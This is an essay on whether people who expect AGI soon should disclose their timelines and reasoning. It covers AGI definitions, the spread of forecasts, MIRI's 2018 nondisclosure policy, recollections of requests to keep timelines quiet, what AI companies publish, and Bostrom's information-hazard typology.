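# Secrecy and open discussion of short AI timelines

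## What can be disclosed about a timeline, and to whom

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or some similar milestone, will arrive. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. People who expect AGI soon disagree about whether to say so in public and how much of their reasoning to share. Some fear that publicity draws money, talent and rival states into the field, bringing AGI closer. Others answer that nobody can check a secret forecast, and that governments cannot prepare for something they haven't been told about. Still others regard the public warnings as advertising for the companies building the technology.

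In the debates of 2017 to 2021, a "short timeline" meant putting substantial probability on arrival within about ten to twenty years, but in those of 2024 to 2026 it means within a few years.

### Terms

Forecasters define AGI differently, and a predicted date means little without the definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records, defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According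 to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A system could pass either test and fail the other. An AI that cheaply did the daily work of every accountant, lawyer and physicist would satisfy the Institute, but it might not be able to discover general relativity, which very few physicists at the 90th percentile would have found. An AI that did discover it, but cost a thousand times a physicist's salary, would fail the Institute's test on cost. Some people who talk about timelines mean a different event. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, lists several, including the moment when AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer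 change the outcome, and human extinction.

A timeline is a probability distribution, so quoting a single year from it loses information. Suppose a forecaster gives 4% to arrival before 2027, 18% to 2027, 16% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over later decades and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but her median, the date by which her probability reaches 50%, is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ran into confusion between these two dates with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

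Timeline reasoning means the arguments and evidence behind a timeline, not the date itself. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, such as developing a training method that lets a model keep working on one task for a week. Safety research makes AI systems safer, for example by finding a way to detect when the model lies about that task.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to do harm. Its taxonomy ranges from dangerous data to merely drawing attention to something. The definition covers only true information. Someone who thinks short timelines are mistaken can still object when a company publicises them, but they are objecting to hype, meaning publicity that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports.

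### Three things to disclose, four audiences

"Should we talk about timelines?" combines several decisions. A person can disclose only a date or probability, such as even odds by 2030. She can also give her general reasoning, for instance that models have improved steadily as developers added computation and that this trend will continue for years. Or she can describe the specific technical path that makes the date seem near to her, including which method, used on what data, would remove which obstacle.

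Audiences also differ in what they can do with the information. Colleagues can find mistakes in an argument or build on it. Policymakers who hear it in private can prepare, or can decide that their country should develop advanced AI first. Investors and companies can act on it by committing money and staff. The general public can press politicians to act, but may stop listening if the predicted year passes and nothing happens.

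Suppose a researcher, Ana, gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2030. Her general reason, which many others share, is that larger training runs keep producing better models and AI systems now do part of the research. Her particular reason is an experiment. Her models used to lose track of tasks longer than a day, as everyone's do, and she fixed this with a method in which a model sets and marks its own practice tasks. A competent team could copy the method within a month from a two-page description.

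| What Ana discloses | Colleagues | Policymakers, in private | Investors and companies | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Even odds by 2030" | Harmless; many already have a similar number | Harmless, and too thin to act on | Mostly harmless, unless she runs a company and is raising money | Harmless to others; costs her credibility if 2030 passes quietly |
| "Larger training runs keep paying off, and AI now helps with research" | Useful: they can look for the flaw | Useful: officials learn what to measure | Old news in 2026; sensitive when few believed it | Old news in 2026 |
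| The self-marking method | Sensitive: they can check it, and one of them may take it to a new employer | Sensitive for little gain: officials can plan without the recipe | Very sensitive: they can build it | Most sensitive: every company and state can read it |

Ana's belief stays the same throughout, but she can publish part of it in a newspaper, while another part should perhaps stay private. The entries are judgements, and people dispute several of them, especially in the middle row, where the answer depends on the year. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that much larger models, trained with more computation and data, will by themselves bring most of the progress towards AGI. In 2018, an investor might have learned where to put his money from a persuasive case for it. By 2026, the large companies had been spending on that basis for years, so hearing it from Ana would change nothing.

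The effect of a disclosure also depends on who makes it. If an unknown student announces that self-marked practice will remove the obstacle, hardly anyone listens, because such claims are common. Many teams would start working on the idea almost immediately if the head of a leading laboratory said the same in a keynote and showed results.

A timeline shared with one audience can reach others. Colleagues change jobs, officials brief journalists, and a public statement can't be made private again. A number alone can also reveal some of the reasoning behind it. If Ana is known for caution and moves her estimate from 2045 to 2030 in a single month, her colleagues will guess that she has seen something, and they may guess what it was because they know what she works on.

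Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to decide what to disclose in the autumn of 2026. It gave METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about eleven weeks with internal data, along with interviews with staff, to judge how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It reported that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also explained the change in general terms. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that help from AI itself was mainly responsible. METR had submitted a report of about a hundred pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate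 other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that saying exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both motives justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much to protect its lead. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It had also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, together with other internal data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

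In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam called the redactions irresponsible. He held up OpenAI and Google as better examples because both have published figures on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the company, sorted by task length. Such figures belong in the middle row of the grid, because outsiders can use them to test a claim about pace without learning a method. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Anthropic could have released more figures of this kind, and METR noted that some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the redacted material.

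### How far apart the forecasts stand

As of November 2026, serious forecasts run from the next year to the middle of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, are at the fast end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone, with no human researchers, than have the best human team in the world with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered in April and May 2026 using the strict definition of AGI given earlier, is at the slow end. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.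 If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 and three quarters by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2047. Since the experts' dates are conditional, the median expert's overall chance of AGI by 2039 was about 20% (a quarter of 80%), compared with the 35 to 65% that Lifland and colleagues gave something very similar by the end of 2027.

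Definitions do not close that gap. Lifland and colleagues have in mind AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar for skill than the 90th percentile, though the Institute adds its limit on cost and requires a majority of panellists to agree. Timing explains some of it. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest single source of their new forecast. (They moved on METR's conclusions, with most of the best evidence still blacked out.)

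The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR posted a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

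Naam argues against the fast view by looking at messy real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about sixteen inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. The task lengths people infer from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. METR also cautions that the acceleration it measured may hold only for well-specified tasks. Zvi thinks the faster forecasters are moving in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The recent record favours the people who expected fast progress, but eighteen months of it is weak evidence for any claim about 2050. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that Todd founded, covers five kinds of expert. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and the reviewers considered none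 of the forecasts especially reliable.

### A short chronology

Until about 2016, people shared their AI timelines fairly freely. In a popular 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, posted a probability distribution centred on the late 2020s on his personal blog. Few people minded, probably partly because hardly any government or large investor was acting on such dates.

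From about 2017, some of the people most worried about AGI became less open about their views. Results from large neural networks had made an early date look plausible to them, and they thought their reasons for expecting one might be useful to the wrong people. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep its new research private by default, and some researchers became unwilling to discuss timeline reasoning with anyone outside a group they trusted.

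Since 2023 companies and researchers have stated short timelines in public. In July of that year OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within the decade. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected at Davos that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the scenario they published that April that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A few weeks later Hassabis moved his estimate for human-level AI to 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists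 and the public take the technology more seriously.

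## What organisations withheld, and what they publish now

The best-documented secrecy in this dispute concerned research results, not timelines. On Thanksgiving 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would stop publishing most of what it discovered. MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The evidence that people customarily kept quiet about timelines is much weaker. It consists of a few people's memories of private conversations, some written down years later.

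### MIRI's nondisclosure policy of 2018

Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote the announcement with several colleagues and called the new rule "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most of its findings "internal-only" unless it deliberately chose to publish one, usually only if it expected a specific safety benefit. This was unusual in a field where researchers routinely post their papers free online before peer review. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI was the first prominent group to move away from publishing all of its findings openly.

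This research was abstract. Soares called its aim "deconfusion", meaning that people could think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity, for example, confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can learn coherent ideas about it from a textbook. MIRI wanted to make the idea of aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task similarly clear.

Soares gave five reasons for keeping this work private:

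1. MIRI was in a hurry. Its staff saw AGI as a likely cause of catastrophe, and recent progress in machine learning had alarmed many of them.
2. Half-finished ideas would help few outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which were far less useful to others than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.
3. Researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to write for a wide audience or defend their hunches to it.
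4. An insight about alignment might also help somebody build more powerful AI. Researchers had been shying away from ideas for fear of this, and they thought more freely when they knew that nothing would leave the room.
5. Even when such a fear turned out to be silly, the rule moved the work of checking it to a better moment. A researcher could tell colleagues about an idea immediately and consider its dangers only if someone proposed publishing it.

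Only the last two depend on the research being dangerous, and Soares used two analogies to explain how it might be. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the square root of "between 4 and 9" is "between 2 and 3". This keeps the error within known limits but doesn't make any calculation faster. Soares thought MIRI should spread discoveries like this as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Publishing discoveries like that might speed up AI development in ways that nobody would notice for five or ten years. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, he favoured long delays.

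Short timelines weakened this argument. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, a new theory would not have time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI could publish it with less worry. Soares kept the rule anyway, explaining in the public announcement that his colleagues disagreed about timelines and that he did not want a policy that was "safe only in worlds where timelines are short". He also said there that many people at MIRI thought short timelines at least plausible, so the rule did not stop MIRI from telling the public what its staff believed about timelines.

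Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would do less to speed up the work of others, and would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. Donors would have less information for deciding whether to support it. Keeping secrets would also cause social difficulties and create administrative work. Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about helping outsiders less, since few of them used MIRI's ideas, but he expected to feel the full effect of the other drawbacks. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because it had then depended more on outreach and had less money.

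Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. Those consequences have been hard to interpret. Soares had reported that researchers at "closed" retreats brainstormed more widely, but this was the impression of people who had chosen to work that way. In December 2020 he wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Secrecy may have contributed by cutting researchers off from criticism, but ambitious theoretical programmes often fail even when conducted openly.

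Other organisations besides MIRI considered such rules. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* later set out the company's rules for preventing leaks of information that could speed up AI. Conjecture published these rules partly so that others could hold it to them. An outsider can judge a rule like Conjecture's or MIRI's without seeing the research it covers.

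### Who asked whom to keep quiet about timelines

In 2019 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, took questions from readers of the online forum LessWrong. CFAR had close ties to MIRI, and its president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board. A user called Riceissa had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of both organisations were confident in very short timelines, and asked whether this was true.

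Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied in a comment. He remembered that people worried about human extinction became guarded about timelines around the time of the Future of Life Institute's second AI conference, held in early 2017 at Asilomar in California. People told him in lowered voices how scared they were but rarely explained why. He wrote that many well-informed people "explicitly recommend not sharing information about timelines", and said he was thinking of people at OpenAI, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford) and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that funded much of the field. He did not include CFAR, where he could not recall discussing timelines with anyone.

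This is a first-hand memory, and Pace was well placed to hear such advice, but he did not say who gave it, when, or what exactly they wanted to keep private. The comment shows that people at several organisations advised silence, but not that any of those organisations had a rule. Pace also guessed that much of the effect came from companies such as DeepMind, which made visitors sign nondisclosure agreements and required employees to get permission before blogging about AI. That would be ordinary commercial secrecy, which companies practise whether or not they fear AGI. He worried that people were copying each other's alarm while the evidence stayed hidden.

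Other participants replied by quoting MIRI's public statements about short timelines. Riceissa had already read them and answered that they did not sound like the private information, which was the reason for asking. If that impression was right, MIRI or CFAR leaders were telling friends something more alarming than they told the public. But the claim is a rumour that reached Riceissa through unnamed intermediaries.

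The evidence is even weaker for another rumour in the thread, that MIRI's leaders took their short timelines from Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google Brain and now heads Anthropic. An anonymous post had made the claim, and Pace had heard something similar from people in machine learning who attended the 2017 conference, though never from anyone at MIRI. Another participant called the idea that MIRI was deferring to Amodei "not even remotely reasonable".

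The most specific testimony comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. As she remembers it, the reason was that a real conversation about timelines among "rationalists", the community around LessWrong, would make AI arrive sooner and so be more dangerous. Taylor later published forecasting work similar to what she'd had in mind and invited readers to judge how dangerous the work was.

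Taylor heard this advice herself, about one blog post, and doesn't say who gave it. She described it about four years later, in a post that was highly critical of MIRI and dealt largely with a severe mental health crisis she had in 2017. Some readers disputed her account of what caused the crisis, and she answered them in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. That dispute gives no particular reason to doubt what she says about the advice.

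Her memory of the 2017 conference also fits with Pace's. Another attendee talked about a "short timelines bug" going around, and she gathered that a prominent researcher was persuading people to expect human-level AGI in five to fifteen years. She and Pace viewed the field's leadership differently but date the change of mood to about the same time, which makes the change fairly credible, although neither of them establishes who started it.

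Taylor also writes that MIRI researchers were told not to ask each other about their projects, in case someone had to admit to working on a secret one. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. This partly conflicts with the policy Soares announced in 2018, which was partly meant to let researchers share ideas with colleagues before worrying about the danger. Taylor had left by then, and MIRI may have changed its practice. In her follow-up, she recalls a conversation that seemed to her to imply that MIRI already knew how to build AGI. Her inference is some evidence of what a researcher could come to believe under those rules, but very little evidence of what MIRI knew.

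In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a LessWrong discussion started by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one commenter recalled a private talk in 2018. The hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They said that they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but they demanded confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was very risky.

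The commenter attended the talk but wrote about it seven years later and, still respecting the confidentiality, named nobody. The hosts were outside advisers, so their request doesn't show what Open Philanthropy asked of its own staff. The commenter believed that this confidentiality had shaped how Open Philanthropy formed and signalled its beliefs at the time, but that is the commenter's interpretation of the organisation's conduct, not something said at the talk.

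These accounts make it likely that some influential people asked others not to discuss short timelines, at least partly because they feared speeding up AI. Taylor and the commenter remember different occasions but give similar reasons. The accounts are little evidence of how common such requests were, and anyone who gave the advice and later changed their mind would have had little reason to write about it.

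Someone else in the 2025 discussion wished that people had published "hashes" of beliefs they could not share. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Anyone with the text can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. Ana, the researcher with the self-marking method, could have written down "even odds of AGI by the end of 2030" in 2018, along with her reasons, and published only the hash. If she revealed the text in 2031, anyone could confirm that she hadn't altered it. She would have needed to add random characters to the text before hashing it, since otherwise a reader could hash the same sentence with every plausible year and see which one matched. Publishing hashes would have settled some later arguments about who believed what, but it would not have helped anybody check her reasoning in 2018.

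### What the same organisations said openly

Much was public during the years when these requests were made. In 2017 MIRI said that its senior staff had reconsidered how far away AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely. MIRI reported no consensus among its researchers. Collectively, they still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not arriving by 2035, for example, but on average they thought it moderately more likely to arrive before then than they had a year or two earlier.

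That statement gives the direction in which opinion had moved and a rough idea of where it stood. It doesn't give a number. "Medium-to-high" could mean 50% or 80%, which would leave either a 50% or a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Nor did the statement give the evidence that had changed people's minds. Someone who heard the private conversations could therefore have learned a good deal more than MIRI had published, even if nobody at MIRI said anything inconsistent with the public version. (Yudkowsky wrote about timelines at length in the same period but refused to name a year.)

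Open Philanthropy had also published a timeline estimate before the 2018 talk. In a 2016 essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. He meant AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. He gave some of his reasons, including deep learning's recent rapid progress and the possibility that a few widely applicable methods would bring rapid progress on many intellectual tasks. He also named the technical advisers he had talked to most, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned that they were junior researchers, friends of his and not a representative sample.

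Karnofsky's figure of "at least 10%" by 2036 is a minimum, so he could have given it while privately taking much shorter timelines seriously. Still, anyone who read the essay knew that a major funder thought AI might transform the world within two decades, and why.

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a far more detailed draft report, which she mentions in *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session with readers of another forum. She estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take, using the human brain as one of her reference points, and then projected when someone could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050. She counted an AI as transformative if it could speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%.

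Cotra posted the draft, with her full timeline reasoning, on LessWrong as a folder that anyone could open, including people at AI companies. She asked for comments, but also asked readers not to spread the draft widely in ways that would lose the detail, such as posting only the main charts on social media. Her reasons were that the report might contain mistakes and that its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

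Cotra's report also helps to show whether Open Philanthropy was hiding a shorter timeline. A participant in the 2025 discussion who had some inside knowledge said that in about 2020 the organisation's median was roughly thirty years away, and that it saw about a 10% chance of utter ruin from AI. That puts the median at about 2050, which matches the one Cotra published. If the participant is right, Open Philanthropy's central estimate was already public by then, although many of its staff privately expected AI sooner.

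Open Philanthropy published a report with a distant date in 2020 but did not publish one suggesting faster progress until early 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT had changed public opinion. Testimony from people close to the work suggests that the delay was more likely due to ordinary slowness than to deliberate withholding. The later report, by Tom Davidson, modelled how quickly AI might advance once it could do much of the work in the economy. Someone who had worked on the engineering said that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the following year adding features, collecting criticism and testing the results. Other reports from the same team had also taken more than a year.

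Individuals in the same circles also wrote openly. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)* (2018), Raymond Arnold, a colleague of Pace's, argued that recent events pointed "towards sooner and faster rather than later". Pace pointed out that Arnold's confidence came partly from trusting someone closer to the research. Arnold also reasoned that DeepMind and other companies probably had projects nobody outside knew about.

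People outside these organisations could therefore learn that short timelines were being considered, and could read one long argument for a date around the middle of the century. They had more trouble finding the argument that had persuaded some insiders to expect AGI within five to fifteen years. Without it, they had to decide how far to trust those insiders.

### MIRI's turn to public communication

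By 2024 MIRI was asking people to speak up. In January its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon described candid public discussion as a means to that end and said such candour was generally a good default.

Bourgon attributed the change to new circumstances. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and the public had been unexpectedly receptive to warnings about extinction. At a 2023 US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI had also begun to value open discussion more as its leading researchers stepped back from their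 own alignment work and had more time to explain their views. MIRI could change its approach without concluding that its caution in 2018 had been a mistake, because it had feared that publishing its own technical discoveries would help capabilities research, and it now had less hope of making such discoveries.

Bourgon also published the results of a poll of most of MIRI's researchers, taken in the autumn of 2023. The median answer was that AGI would arrive in nine years, which would be 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52, but the majority expected AGI in under ten. Six years before the poll, MIRI had told the public only that there was a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035.

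In a companion post, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI's communications manager rejected advice to be more diplomatic. The manager wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public. This is another report of such a gap, but it concerns the danger of AI more than timelines, and it comes from an advocate who names nobody. The post ended by asking people who had been "in the know" about the risk, and had kept silent or talked only to other insiders, to reconsider and start by talking to their friends and family.

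### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The leading companies now publish dates and measurements that people in 2018 might have shared only with friends. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two internal goals: an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might fail completely, but that being open about the goals was in the public interest because the possible effects were so large. Taylor remembers almost the opposite reasoning, that high stakes were a reason to keep an estimate private.

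In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, the intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human help, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). OpenAI kept March 2028 as its target for the automated researcher.

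However, a company may set a target date earlier than it expects to succeed, to motivate its staff or attract investors. Its managers could sincerely aim for March 2028 while privately expecting success in 2031. Altman attached no probability to either date, so outsiders know what OpenAI is trying to do and can later check whether it did, but they can't tell from the announcement how likely the company thinks it is to succeed.

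In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how well Claude can judge its own contribution. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to the company's internal projects. METR had such access for its assessment that autumn, but the public saw only a redacted version of that assessment.

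Both companies keep their methods largely private. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or how its dataset was assembled. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Anthropic gave the same reasons for its redactions in 2026. The companies thus disclose a date and a broad measure of progress, roughly what a cautious person in 2018 would have thought safe, and withhold the technical path.

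The companies have also left out some information that carries little technical risk. Altman's targets and Anthropic's 26% don't show how likely each company's researchers think AGI is by a given year, or how much they disagree. MIRI's poll reported both in a footnote, without disclosing how to build AGI.

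## The case for saying less: timeline reasoning as hazardous information

People who ask others to keep quiet about timelines, as somebody asked Taylor to, generally fear that talking would bring AGI closer. They have three mechanisms in mind, and a person can believe in one and doubt the others. Explaining why AGI is near may show others how to build it. Merely claiming that it is near may attract people who want powerful AI and ignore the danger. Refusing to talk, if anyone notices, may lead rivals to conclude that there is something worth finding.

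### Bostrom's typology

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information reaches people and by the harm that follows. He lists six ways it can reach them, four of which matter here.

| Hazard | How the risk arises | Example about timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone spreads specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen | Ana publishes the code for her self-marking method |
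| Idea | Someone spreads a general idea without the details | Ana says that models could mark their own practice tasks |
| Attention | Someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public | A famous researcher urges everyone to reread an old paper on self-marking |
| Signalling | People's words or actions indirectly reveal some hidden quality of theirs | Ana suddenly won't discuss practice tasks, and colleagues guess that she has found something |

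(The other two involve bad examples that people copy and vivid descriptions that set off harmful states of mind.)

Bostrom's second list covers harms ranging from spoiled films to nuclear war. The most relevant is the development hazard, in which progress in some field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. He notes that risks from advanced AI can be development hazards, like those from any other dangerous technology. He uses "competitiveness hazard" for the risk that a particular rival will learn something and pull ahead.

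Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Showing that timeline reasoning is one of them therefore doesn't settle whether to withhold it. He thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because information is so useful and ignorance is dangerous too.

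### Revealing the path

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, gave the simplest version of the argument in a 2019 LessWrong discussion. If someone expects AGI soon because technique X and technique Y may work well together, announcing this makes it more likely that somebody will combine them and bring AGI sooner. The employee compared the situation to early work on nuclear weapons, when a physicist who privately suspected that a bomb was possible had good reason not to discuss it openly.

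Bostrom calls this an idea hazard and uses the same example. A well-prepared developer may need only the bare idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction to work out the details. Sometimes demonstrating that something can be done is enough.

A participant in a later discussion gave a harmless example from their own experience. In about 2014 they noticed that a song, once converted into a chart of its frequencies over time, is basically a picture, so methods for altering pictures might also work on music. The first similar paper they knew of appeared in 2018. The participant thought that a post in 2014 might have brought this work forward, but could equally imagine that the idea was poor or that nobody would have acted on it. Record companies own the large music libraries and need to stay on good terms with musicians, so they may have had little interest in such research.

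The MIRI employee admitted that keeping quiet has a downside even for the person who does it. Other people may already have tried to combine X and Y and found that it doesn't work. Someone who tells nobody about the idea will never hear this and may go on expecting AGI soon for a bad reason. The employee suggested discussing such ideas in private, which should bring out many of the crucial facts, and doubted that public discussion would do much better.

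### Drawing attention to AI

A claim with no technical content can also do harm if listeners accept only half of it. Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, illustrates this with a story. You want a friend to worry about AI, so you plan to argue that it could become enormously powerful within your lifetimes and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. You start with AI's power, because it is easier to understand and your friend won't worry about carelessness unless they accept that point. Your friend accepts only the first point, concludes that the right people should build AI first, and goes to help them.

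Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this in several significant instances but shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check the claim. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, where he thought the habit of staying ahead of other countries was strongest. The hosts of the confidential 2018 talk feared the same reaction.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests why the half about power might survive while the warning gets lost. People alter ideas as they repeat them, and the versions that spread best tend to be simpler and more striking than the original. In the group's partly hypothetical example, a researcher gives careful reasons to think about the dangers of AGI and discusses strategies for reducing them, but the newspaper articles that readers share have a picture of the Terminator, a headline about extinction within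 twenty years, and nothing about the strategies. The group's real example is 80,000 Hours, which popularised "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate more) but thought that only a minority of people should do it. 80,000 Hours became known mainly for advocating earning to give, and believes this put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

The group describes many of its claims as speculative, and it feared that the Terminator article would make people respect AI safety work less, not that it would make them rush to build AI. But the same process misleads Karnofsky's friend, because "AI will soon be very powerful" is simpler than any explanation of why its builders might lose control of it.

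This mechanism is an attention hazard. Bostrom warned against assuming that discussing an already public idea can do no further harm, because more discussion makes the idea more prominent. He also observed that the danger sometimes lies in partial information, in which case the best response may be to provide more.

Karnofsky took that second course. He opposed spreading the message that powerful AI is imminent, or that AI is somehow dangerous, without adding that it might turn against the people who build it. The word "dangerous" alone suggests "powerful and important", and the added warning gives listeners a reason not to rush. He preferred repeated conversations between people who know each other to viral posts, and he disagreed with the view that raising awareness had so far done more harm than good. His advice is compatible with keeping X and Y secret, because a person can explain at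 length why AGI would be dangerous while saying very little about why it is near.

### Inferences from silence

The same MIRI employee used the Space Shuttle to argue that secrecy has to cover strategy as well as technical details. The United States justified the Shuttle as a way to save money, though the employee said it obviously wouldn't. The Soviet Union assumed that the American government was behaving rationally, concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when the Americans revealed that use. The employee thought that if there had been a secret use, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't, even if they would never have found it from scratch.

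The story is good evidence that a rival may copy behaviour it can't explain. It is weaker evidence that a rival can recover a secret this way, since on this account the Soviets were looking for a secret that did not exist. The Americans had also given a bad explanation, so this was not a case of pure silence. In his discussion of attention hazards, Bostrom makes the general point that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in understanding it. His signalling hazard fits too, although his main examples of it concern reputation, such as serious academics who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks.

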